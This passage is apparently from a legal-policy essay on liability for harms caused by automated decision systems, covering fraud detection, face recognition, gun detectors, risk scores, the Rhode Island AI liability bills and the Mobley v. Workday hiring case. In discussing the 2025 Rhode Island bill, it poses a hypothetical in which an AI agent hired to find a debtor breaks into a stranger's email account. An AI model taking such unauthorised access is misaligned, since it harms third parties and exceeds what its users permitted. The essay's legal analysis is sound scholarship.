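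This line can be awkward in a case like Michigan's, where software and staff could apply the same rules. Suppose two claimants miss the same questionnaire. Software applies a bad rule and finds against one of them, and a caseworker applies the same rule and finds against the other. Both suffer the same harm, but Tilley's rule would compensate the first whether or not anybody was careless, while the second would have to prove negligence.

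An agency could also escape strict liability by paying somebody to click "approve". Tilley acknowledges that people tend to trust computers too much, and suggests that failing to supervise them properly may come to count as a kind of fault. That would cover an official who approves findings without looking, but not one who looks carefully and cannot see the mistake, which is the gap Andrew Selbst identified in negligence law. In that case the victim would be worse off than if there had been no reviewer, because strict liability would then have applied.

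Tilley's moral claim is also open to question, because human attention is valuable to a claimant if it makes the decision more accurate or gives her somebody to explain herself to, and a hurried caseworker may do neither. If software produces fewer false accusations than caseworkers do, and a person hears every appeal promptly, many claimants might reasonably prefer the software. Tilley could answer that the agency still has no right to make that choice for them. Her argument is strongest when software produces a serious accusation and nobody with the power to withdraw it will listen to the claimant.

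She accepts one limit, that negligence should govern practices a community has embraced. But she warns against inferring acceptance from widespread use, because suspects cannot opt out of face recognition and pedestrians cannot find crossings without self-driving cars. Her warning applies particularly well to affected persons, since they usually had no say in whether the technology spread.

### Why care alone leaves too much screening

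The economic argument is about how each rule affects the deployer's behavior, not about blame. In a 1980 article, Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does a thing from how much of it they do. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road can still hit a pedestrian occasionally, and the more she drives, the more pedestrians she will hit on average. Under negligence, a careful driver pays for none of these accidents. She has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to take a trip, so she drives too much.

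For an agency that screens claims, let b(n) be the benefit of screening n cases, c the cost of reasonable care in each case, and h the expected harm that remains despite that care. Society does best when the agency chooses n to maximise

b(n) − n(c + h)

Under negligence, a careful agency never pays h, so it maximises b(n) − nc. It keeps adding cases until the last one is worth only c, although it should stop when the last one is worth c + h. Under strict liability it also pays h, so its interest is the same as society's.

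Suppose screening one case gains an agency $100. Without human review, the expected harm to the person screened is $150. Review costs $20 and cuts the expected harm to $90. Since $20 is less than the $60 of harm it prevents, a court applying Learned Hand's test would call review reasonable care. The net results are:

| Agency's choice | Society | Agency under negligence | Agency under strict liability |
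|---|---|---|---|
| Screen without review | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Screen with review | −$10 | $80 | −$10 |
| Do not screen | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With review, the agency gains $100, but the review costs $20 and the remaining harm is $90. That is a net social loss of $10, so the agency should leave the case alone. Under negligence it goes ahead, because once it has reviewed the case it owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps $80. Under strict liability it would pay $110 to gain $100, so it leaves the case alone.

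Under strict liability, the agency would still screen every case worth more to it than the $110 cost. Under negligence, it screens every case worth more than $20. If it has 10,000 cases with gains spread evenly between nothing and $200, it screens 4,500 under strict liability and 9,000 under negligence. The extra 4,500 cases gain an average of $65 and cost $110 each, for a total social loss of $202,500. The people screened in those cases bear $405,000 of expected harm, which the agency does not have to pay for under negligence.

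In a private market, prices lead to the same overuse. In Shavell's example, careful taxi firms that do not pay for injured pedestrians charge fares that leave out the cost of those injuries, so people take too many rides. Suppose a careful firm screens job applicants for employers at a cost of $20 each, and each screening still carries $5 of expected harm to the applicant. Under negligence, competition pushes the price down to $20, and an employer who values the service at $22 buys it. Under strict liability, the price would be $25, and that employer would not buy it.

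Strict liability can also improve care in ways that no court would notice. In his later article, Shavell gives the example of a construction firm that might replace an old crane if it had to pay for every accident, but not if a victim first had to prove that the firm needed a new one. Police forces and agencies make many choices of this kind, such as how similar two faces must be before an examiner sees the match, or how often to update wage records. A court applying strict liability does not have to judge these choices, because it only has to determine causation and the amount of harm.

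The model is less clear-cut when victims can also affect the risk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability can still take account of a victim's carelessness, such as ignoring repeated letters. It gives victims less reason to cut back on the activity itself, but few would want people to claim fewer of the benefits they are owed. Job applications are a harder case, since an applicant who could claim compensation for every mistaken rejection might apply for jobs he did not want.

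### Objections from public budgets, outside benefits and safer machines

A benefits agency does not maximise profit, so it may not respond to liability as a taxi firm does. Its managers care about budgets, deadlines and political criticism, but the argument only requires them to care about money they could have spent on something else. If damages come out of the agency's own budget, managers have a reason to screen less or to screen more accurately. If the state treasury pays, they may have almost no reason to do either, and if the law makes the agency immune, it owes no damages. Strict liability for public bodies therefore needs a rule about which budget the damages come from.

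Even under strict liability, an agency will screen too much if it counts all the money it collects as a benefit. Collecting money from a claimant transfers it from her to the agency, and society gains only indirectly, for example if fewer people cheat in future. Michigan's penalty against Cahoo was four times the benefits it reclaimed, so an agency's revenue can far exceed any such gain. That is a reason to keep penalties out of the agency's budget, but it does not make negligence a better rule.

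Policing raises the opposite problem, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the police force. Shavell addresses this with the example of a blasting firm that causes $5,000 of harm per job and brings $1,000 of benefits to others, so it should face a net charge of $4,000. The firm pays $5,000 under strict liability and nothing under negligence, but strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy brings the net charge to $4,000. Suppose each case in the screening example also brings $30 of benefit to outsiders. Screening with review is then worth $20 to society, but an agency under strict liability will still stop screening unless somebody pays it the $30.

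Courts may not need to know much to apply strict liability, but whoever sets the subsidy has to estimate the benefits to outsiders. That is difficult for face recognition, where the benefit might be a burglary that never happened. But taxpayers already fund the police because the public benefits. A city council that thinks face recognition is worth its mistakes can add money for compensation to the police budget, where voters can see what the mistakes cost.

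The worry that strict liability would discourage the use of systems that are better than the people they replace applies only if the law treats software more harshly than staff. In the earlier example, the agency's staff wrongly accuse 40 of every 10,000 claimants, while software would wrongly accuse 20. Suppose each false accusation causes a $3,000 loss. If the agency pays only for the software's errors, switching to software adds $60,000 to its bill. If it pays for every false accusation, switching cuts the bill from $120,000 to $60,000.

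The agency should be strictly liable for false accusations of fraud, whether software or staff make them. This fits Posner's point that danger belongs to activities, since the dangerous activity is accusing people of fraud. It also fits Fletcher's principle. Tilley would instead hold the agency strictly liable for the software's 20 errors, but liable for the staff's 40 only where they were careless. She accepts that delegating a decision can be a wrong even when it is efficient and low-risk. Anyone who cares mainly about how many people are falsely accused should reject her distinction.

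A less familiar problem arises when few victims sue. If only a quarter of the harm caused by the agency in the table leads to a successful claim, then under strict liability screening without review costs the agency $37.50 on average. Screening with review costs it $42.50, made up of $20 for the review and $22.50 in claims, so it drops the review and keeps screening. Under negligence it still reviews, because spending $20 frees it from $37.50 of liability. Strict liability therefore produces more harm than negligence in this case.

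The comparison assumes that equal numbers of victims win under both rules. In practice fewer may win under negligence, since each has to prove that the agency skipped the review. The agency would drop the review under strict liability if successful claims covered a third of the harm or less, and under negligence if they covered less than about 13 percent. A legislature could close the gap between the harm and what the agency pays by making it pay a multiple of each loss, or by requiring it to find and compensate the people it wrongly accused without waiting for them to sue.

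## The view that the developer should pay bystanders

A police force can decide whether to act on a face match, but it can't retrain the software, and the same flaw may mislead every other force that uses it. Supporters of developer liability therefore want injured bystanders to be able to sue the company that built the system. American law already lets bystanders sue the maker of a defective car or power tool, and much of the argument is about whether decision-making software belongs in the same category.

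### From the buyer to the bystander

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the party that had sold it to them. Courts made exceptions for a few dangerous things, such as mislabelled poison. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was riding in it when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and he fell out. Buick's contract was with the dealer, and it had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it.

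In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care even though he had bought his car from a dealer. A maker had this duty if its product was reasonably certain to endanger "life and limb" when carelessly made, and if the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use the product without testing it again. Cardozo pointed out that Buick accepted a duty to protect only the dealer, who was the person least likely to use the car.

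The decision protected strangers less than its reputation suggests. MacPherson was a buyer, though not from Buick, and he still had to prove carelessness. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Myths of MacPherson*, reject the popular readings that Cardozo recognised a duty of care to the whole world or an early form of strict liability. Cardozo also left open whether the maker of a component, such as the wheel company, could be liable. This matters for AI because vendors often build products around another company's model, as DataWorks Plus did with face-matching software from NEC and Rank One. According to Sharkey, California's highest court has since extended strict product liability to component makers.

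A 1962 crash near Northridge, California, led to a separate liability rule for bystanders. Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon with fewer than 2,800 miles on it when sparks flew from underneath. The car swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. California already made manufacturers strictly liable to people who used their defective products, but Waters had not been using the Rambler.

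In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), Justice Peters held that Waters, a bystander, could rely on strict liability too. Buyers can inspect a car or choose a reputable maker, but a bystander "ordinarily has no such opportunities". If the law drew any distinction, he thought, it should protect bystanders more. The court applied the same rule to the dealer because it might be the only company a victim could reach and because it could press the manufacturer for safer cars. The dealer and manufacturer could then settle how to share the cost.

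This reasoning fits benefit claimants and job applicants well. But anyone who sues must still show that the system is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the rule covers that kind of harm. The rule usually covers only bodily injury and property damage, which would defeat Patti Jo Cahoo's claim for lost money.

Elmore did not need to produce the broken part. The court thought a jury could infer from the sparks, a gouge in the road and the car's low mileage that the drive shaft had been defective when the dealer sold the car. Someone wrongly accused by software might similarly prove a defect from a pattern of errors. A single error would be much weaker evidence than a fallen drive shaft, because drive shafts don't fall off sound cars, while even a well-designed fraud detector will sometimes accuse the wrong person.

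Strict product liability is also less strict for software than its name suggests. Sharkey explains that courts apply it most firmly to manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its blueprint, like a bottle with a hairline crack. Copies of a face-matching program are normally identical, so a claimant will usually have to argue that the design is defective. Most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

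Suppose a more cautious setting would prevent ten false arrests a year, each causing $20,000 of harm, but would also lose leads that are worth $300,000 to the public. The change would save $200,000 and cost $300,000, so a court might well find the existing design acceptable, and the ten people arrested would get nothing from the developer. This comparison is close to Learned Hand's test for negligence, except that the court examines the product instead of the developer's conduct.

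### The risk score in Rodgers v. Christie

New Jersey has largely moved away from cash bail. Before deciding whether to release a defendant, its judges must consider the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor formula from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. The formula estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime.

In April 2017 state police arrested Jules Black on a charge of possessing a gun as a felon. According to the complaint in the case that followed, the court released Black the next day because of a low score, and three days later Black murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation under the state's product liability statute, arguing that the formula was defective because it left out warning signs such as possession of a firearm. Her son had even less connection to the software than a benefit claimant does, because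 the score was about Black.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Product Liability for Risk Assessment Tool* (2019) reprints much of trial judge Joseph Rodriguez's decision to dismiss the case. He considered the formula information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech, rather than a product. He added that Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the formula was the legal cause of the death, because the judge at a bail hearing has complete discretion to reject its recommendation.

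In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the appeals court agreed that the formula was not a product. Judge Krause gave two reasons: the foundation had not distributed it commercially, which Rodgers did not contest on appeal, and it was not tangible property or anything like it. The court did not decide causation, and its opinion is not binding precedent.

The lack of commercial distribution would not help most vendors. DataWorks Plus and Workday, for example, both charge customers for their systems.

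Tangibility is a poor test for software. The Restatement that Krause applied treats electricity as a product, and Sharkey cites courts that treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them directly. Another court protected the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers became seriously ill, reasoning that the book was "pure thought and expression." A risk score seems closer to the chart, since a court uses it in a fixed procedure and nobody consults it for its ideas. The free speech argument has some force for a nine-factor formula that a clerk could work out on paper, because the threat of a lawsuit on behalf of a murder victim might stop researchers from publishing such formulas. The argument is weaker for a commercial system whose customers see only the result.

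Judicial discretion is a better reason on these facts, because a judge is independent and has other evidence to consider. But a general rule based on human discretion would protect developers whenever a customer kept a human in the process, even one who nearly always agreed with the software. Customers buy advisory scores because they expect the scores to change some decisions.

A court could instead ask whether a better score would probably have changed the decision. Suppose judges release 95 of every 100 defendants with low scores and 60 of every 100 with high scores. If a flawed formula gives low scores to 100 defendants who should have had high ones, judges release 95 of them, and correct scores would have kept 35 of those 95 in jail. If one of the 95 killed someone, the victim's mother would lose, because she could show only a 37 percent chance that a correct score would have prevented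 the death, and she would have to show that it was more likely than not. A claimant might win if the agency that harmed them followed nearly every flag its system raised.

### Software as a product since Rodgers

Other courts have been more willing to apply product law to software. Sharkey describes a Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft*, that resembles *Elmore*. A Lyft driver hit a pedestrian, who blamed the ride-hailing app for making drivers look away from the road. The court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the risk. California courts have split over social media. A state court considered the platforms too unlike static goods to count as products, but a federal court allowed claims about particular features, such as endless feeds.

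In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother brought the case after her teenage son killed himself following long exchanges with a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Rodgers*, but it came in a preliminary ruling about harm to a user rather than a bystander.

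Sharkey wants courts to ask whether a system is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm. She also describes an approach that treats off-the-shelf software as a product and custom software as a service. Workday's platform would probably count as a product under either test. A fraud-detection system tailored to one state might count as a service under the second, and the claimant would then have to prove negligence. The European Union avoided this problem by defining software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive.

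### A missed gun and a false alarm

Two lawsuits against Omnilert involve opposite errors. The Virginia company sells software that looks for guns in footage from a building's existing cameras. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot Antonyous Henin in the arm, killed another student, and then killed himself. The software issued no alert before the shooting.

Henin sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in May 2026. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), he accuses Omnilert of defective design, failure to warn of the system's limits, negligent misrepresentation and deceptive marketing. He accuses the installer of negligence.

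Omnilert said in a statement to WPLN News, published with *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, that the school district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. According to the company, the only one of those cameras in the cafeteria was pointing at a different part of the room, and it later detected the guns of police officers responding to the shooting.

If that is right, a better model would not have helped, and the failure-to-warn claim looks stronger. But the warning would have gone to the district, so Henin would have to show that the district would then have extended the system to more cameras and that an alert would have come in time to protect him. Omnilert believes the gun was hidden until the shooting.

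The false alarm happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025. Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating Doritos with three friends after football practice. According to their complaint, as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. One officer attributed the response to "the Omnilert."

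The alert had gone out at 7:04 p.m. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) reports that the software estimated a 90 percent chance of a gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the images and forwarded them. School and police officials saw the mistake and cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

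The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They claim the company was negligent in providing its services, according to the campaign page *Omnilert*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Negligence is a natural claim because people at Omnilert checked the alert, so part of what the company sold was a service.

A product claim about the software's sensitivity would be difficult, because making a detector less sensitive prevents some false alarms but also makes it miss more guns. Maryland's education inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, notes that not all of the other alerts were mistakes, because some involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look.

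The inspector general also found that people who enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. Showing the message on every version of the image would be cheap and would not cause the software to miss any guns. The students' strongest design-defect claim would therefore be about the alert screen. The principal's mistake would not necessarily defeat that claim, because a clearer screen is meant to prevent that kind of mistake.

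### Gabriel Weil and the Rhode Island bills

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supports holding developers liable when the law would hold a person liable for doing what the AI system did. Under this approach, courts need not decide whether software is a product or has a defect. Rhode Island legislators put it into bills in 2025 and 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), argues that victims of an unexpected AI error usually have no claim against a blameless user and struggle to prove that the developer was careless.

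Rhode Island's 2025 bill, introduced in the House as H 5224 (*An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*) and in the Senate as S 358, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to systems derived from them. It protected only people who were not users of the model, and it excluded defamation.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to find a debtor's address, and the agent breaks into a stranger's email account to look for it. Under the 2025 bill, a court would ask whether the break-in would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. It plainly would be, so the developer would be liable no matter how carefully it had trained the model. The exception is if the user, or an intermediary that had modified the model, intended the break-in or could reasonably have anticipated it.

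Some torts and crimes require a guilty state of mind. If a person acting as the AI agent did would have known that the access was unauthorised, the court would presume that the agent knew too. The developer could present evidence against the presumption, but it could not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

The developer would have two defences. It could prove that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, but that defence would fail here because careful debt collectors don't break into email accounts. It could also prove a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be a tort or crime for a person. If the agent had simply failed to find the address, the developer would owe nothing under the bill.

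The bill's approach resembles an employer's liability for its staff. Employer liability has no standard for judging software's behaviour, and the bill supplies one by comparing the software with a careful human. A victim therefore gets nothing if a careful human would have made the same mistake.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), is much broader. It has no size threshold and counts anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system as a developer. It also covers "all injuries", whether or not the victim was a user, although the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) described it as a bill about harm to non-users when opposing it. Including users weakens the moral case, which rests on a bystander's inability to test the system or negotiate over losses.

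Another change would help bystanders. Under the 2025 wording, developers were not liable for conduct that the user could reasonably have anticipated. An agency that knows its fraud detector makes mistakes can anticipate a false flag, so the developer would not be liable, and under a negligence rule a careful agency would not be liable either. The 2026 wording excludes only conduct that the user or an intermediary intended or negligently caused, so the developer could be liable even if the agency knew that errors would happen and used the system responsibly.

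The 2026 text also strengthened the defences, which in 2025 had applied only to the bill's own strict liability. They became "absolute" and extended to liability under the common law and existing statutes, so a developer could use them against an ordinary negligence or product claim. But they still refer to a "covered model", which the new text no longer defines, so it is unclear which developers could use them.

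PRA Group's *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) objected that the bill would cover companies its sponsors probably did not have in mind. The bill's wording supports this objection, because a business that adjusts a small model for its own use would count as a developer under it.

None of these bills got far. A House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study in February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224*, and BillTrack50 records the same result for the Senate bill that March. The last action it lists for H 8052 is also a recommendation for further study, on March 26, 2026.

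### Three decisions under the 2026 text

Cahoo would gain nothing from H 8052. The bill defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs, and a developer as someone who trains or fine-tunes a model. Michigan's system followed rules that people had written, so it probably would not count as an AI system, and FAST Enterprises had not trained it.

A trained fraud detector that confused two claimants with similar names would be a better candidate for developer liability, because a person who accused someone of fraud without comparing Social Security numbers would have been careless. The caseworker's failure to check the flag would not clearly protect the developer, because the exclusion covers negligence that led to the system's conduct, and the caseworker was careless only afterwards. The exclusion would probably apply if the agency had supplied a corrupted wage file. The claimant's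 main problem would be that her loss is purely financial, because the system's conduct must still meet the elements of negligence, including a duty of care.

The bill would probably not reach a biased rejection by hiring software. A recruiter who turns down a good applicant is not usually negligent, and discrimination in hiring is mainly a violation of statutes, not a tort or a crime. The bill might make the applicant worse off, because the developer could use the absolute defence against a claim under Rhode Island's own discrimination statutes. The developer could call the bias a capabilities failure, since the employer wanted the best candidates and the software failed to find them. A state law could not remove Derek Mobley's federal claims.

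The conduct test would be hard to apply to a false face match. In Robert Williams's case the software only produced a list of similar faces, and a person who offered such a list as a lead would probably not have committed a tort. Nobody could search millions of photographs by eye, so it is unclear what standard of care a court would use for humans performing "the same function". The claim would be stronger if the software had declared that the man in the shop was Williams, since a careful examiner might have seen that he was not. Even then, the developer could blame the police if the error came from a poor picture that they had carelessly chosen.

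Of these examples, the bill most plausibly covers the case of the confused names, and even then only if the court recognizes the loss. It is better suited to AI agents that do something a person could be sued for than to software that scores people.

### Frontier models as products

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*. The bill would treat frontier models as products under each state's existing law. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with 10²⁶ operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. To decide whether a model was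 defective, courts would consider its testing, its security and the means of human control.

The bill excludes narrow, single-task tools, which seems to leave out dedicated face-matching and gun-detection software. It would mainly help people affected by a decision system that a vendor had built on a frontier model. Developers, distributors and deployers could then be jointly and severally liable. The bill would also void indemnity clauses and other contract terms that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

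Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal version, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still described courts as unsure whether AI models are products.

### Unforeseen uses and open models

NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, opposed a chatbot bill in Illinois by telling legislators that AI outputs, unlike a defective brake pad, are "impossible to fully predict". Developers could make the same objection to paying for false accusations.

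Selbst's point that the kinds of harm are foreseeable is a good reply for specialised tools. Three years before the incident at Kenwood, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that gun detectors could lead to confrontations over phones and toys, as he recalls in *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man* (2025). A developer that knows how its customers use a system can estimate what the errors will cost and include that in the price. If a gun detector in 600 schools led to two wrongful detentions a year, each causing $100,000 of harm, the cost would be about $333 per school each year. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring of 165 schools, or about $3,400 per school.

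The objection is stronger for general-purpose models. A benefits agency could build a fraud checker on one without the developer knowing. Sharkey's answer draws on a Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, about a company that made turbines to which others added parts containing asbestos. The court held that the company could be liable for failing to warn if it had reason to know about the added parts. By analogy, a developer that learns that agencies are using its model to accuse people of fraud might have to warn them or add safeguards. If the developer had no reason to know about this use, the agency is the better party to pay because it chose the use.

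On this reasoning, the Future of Life Institute's bill is backwards for people wrongly accused or rejected, because it covers the general-purpose developers who know least about a particular decision and exempts many of the specialists who know most. This coverage makes more sense for catastrophic harm, the bill's main focus.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, can't monitor every copy or withdraw a faulty one, and they may earn nothing from users to cover the cost of claims. The size threshold in the 2025 Rhode Island bill would have exempted small projects. Under the 2026 bill, a university group that released a small face-matching model could be liable for a false match years later, however carefully it had tested the model, if the system's conduct met the human test and no user or intermediary was at fault. Some groups would probably stop releasing models,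 and outside researchers would have fewer systems to inspect for errors.

A developer's inability to recall a model is also a reason to test it thoroughly before release, and the person arrested is harmed just as much when the software is free. One compromise would be to exempt developers who give a model away and hold liable whoever turns it into a decision-making product. The requirement of commercial distribution that helped the foundation in *Rodgers* already offers some support for this. But a large company might give away a model to sell computing power or support for it, so the exemption would have to depend on how the company makes money as well as on whether the model is free.

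## The view that vendor and deployer should both answer

A job applicant rejected by biased software loses a chance of work. Product liability rarely covers that kind of loss, and the Rhode Island bills would probably not cover it either. American discrimination law offers another route, because it applies to employers' agents as well as employers. Supporters of this route think every organisation that takes part in a decision should be liable to the person affected. The companies can then settle between themselves who ends up paying.

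One practical argument for holding both liable is that a rejected job applicant, who sees neither the vendor's model nor the employer's settings, can't know which of them was at fault. If only one of the two is liable, each can blame the other, and she loses if she sues the wrong one.

### Mobley's suit against the vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically black college, and has worked in IT support and customer service for large employers. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already a contractor in a role with much the same requirements.

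In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers that had rejected him. A suit against any one employer would have been about a single rejection, which proves very little. The pattern he alleges shows up only when the employers are taken together, and all of them used Workday.

The federal statutes Mobley relies on forbid discrimination by an "employer", which they define to include "any agent of" an employer. Workday replied that, as a software vendor, it was not covered. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as its customers' agent. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed, but his claims of disparate impact survived. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without justification, whether or not anyone intended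 it. The law firm Proskauer notes that Lin relied partly on the "sheer number of rejections" and their timing.

Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Lin read the text as making the agents liable too. She tested Workday's reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers who buy it don't know that it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so under Workday's reading nobody would be liable for it.

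The hypothetical is a good argument for making vendors liable for deliberate discrimination. It is a weaker argument for the claims that survived, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing about it. Lin's comparison with an older case, *Spirt*, is more useful for those claims. An appeals court held that a company running a pension scheme for employers was liable as their agent for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employers an automated system that made the same calculations.

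Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found candidates for employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had supported both that theory and the one she accepted. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes the commission's comparison with tax software, which counts as a tax preparer under federal rules if it gives more than "mere mechanical assistance".

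### The nationwide collective and the 1.1 billion applications

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The phrase means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

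One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether any score below "strong" would count too.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that "widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" and that the estimate ignored the limits in her definition. The 1.1 billion figure counts applications, not people, and includes applications from people under 40 and applications to employers that never switched on the AI features. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined.

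The order treats having to compete on unequal terms as the injury, so an older applicant can ask the court to make Workday change its software without proving that she would have got the job. Money is harder to get because her qualifications could matter and the court might have to assess each person's loss separately. A win for the applicants might do more to prevent future harm than to compensate for past harm, at least at first.

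### The rulings of 2026

Workday next challenged the age claim, arguing that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets existing employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive (2026) reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had both ruled this way, each sitting with all its judges. Workday added that Congress had tried and failed to amend the act to cover applicants. A California trial court had ruled for applicants in 2017, but Workday said that decision rested on deference to the EEOC. The Supreme Court ended such deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must determine the best reading of a statute themselves.

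Lin ruled for the applicants on March 6, 2026. She held that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference, that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed amendments, and that the EEOC's longstanding view was still persuasive. The foundation of AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, had urged this result. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, the foundation told the court that the question affects millions of older people trying to enter or re-enter the workforce.

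That is a strong reason for Congress to protect applicants, but it doesn't settle what the act says. Two full appeals courts have read it the other way, so Workday has a serious argument. A higher court may not hear that argument for some time. In July Lin refused to allow an early appeal because it would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). If Workday eventually wins on this point, the federal age collective action will fail, but the claims about race, sex and disability rest on other statutes.

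By then the case had grown to include more plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, as well as claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday objected that many applicants did not live in California. On June 22 Lin let the state claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday also argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin relied on *Raines*, a 2023 decision of California's highest court, which makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activity. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

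The applicants had less success getting evidence. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled in May that the company did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it, so the applicants cannot use that data to check Workday's claim.

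No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In deciding whether to dismiss claims, Lin assumed the allegations were true and considered whether the law would then provide a remedy. Bussing sums up the much-discussed March order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

Evidence will matter more at the next stage. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify further classes that, it said, would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of the people who joined. Two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. The applicants'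 expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday also compared employers that had enabled one of the features with employers that had not. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second, as one would expect if the software made no difference. But most job applications fail anyway, so a modest bias would be hard to see in a few people's records. If a biased ranking cut someone's chance of an interview from 4 percent to 2 percent, she could expect two interviews from 100 applications instead of four, a difference that could easily be luck. A comparison across all applicants would be much more informative, which is an argument for letting them sue as a group.

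### Assent, acting for another, and control

The statutes do not define "agent", and the Supreme Court has told judges to give such words their common-law meaning. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Cheng-chi Chang, a research fellow at New York University, takes that meaning from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, another of the American Law Institute's summaries. Chang argues that the ruling against Workday can survive *Loper Bright* on this basis.

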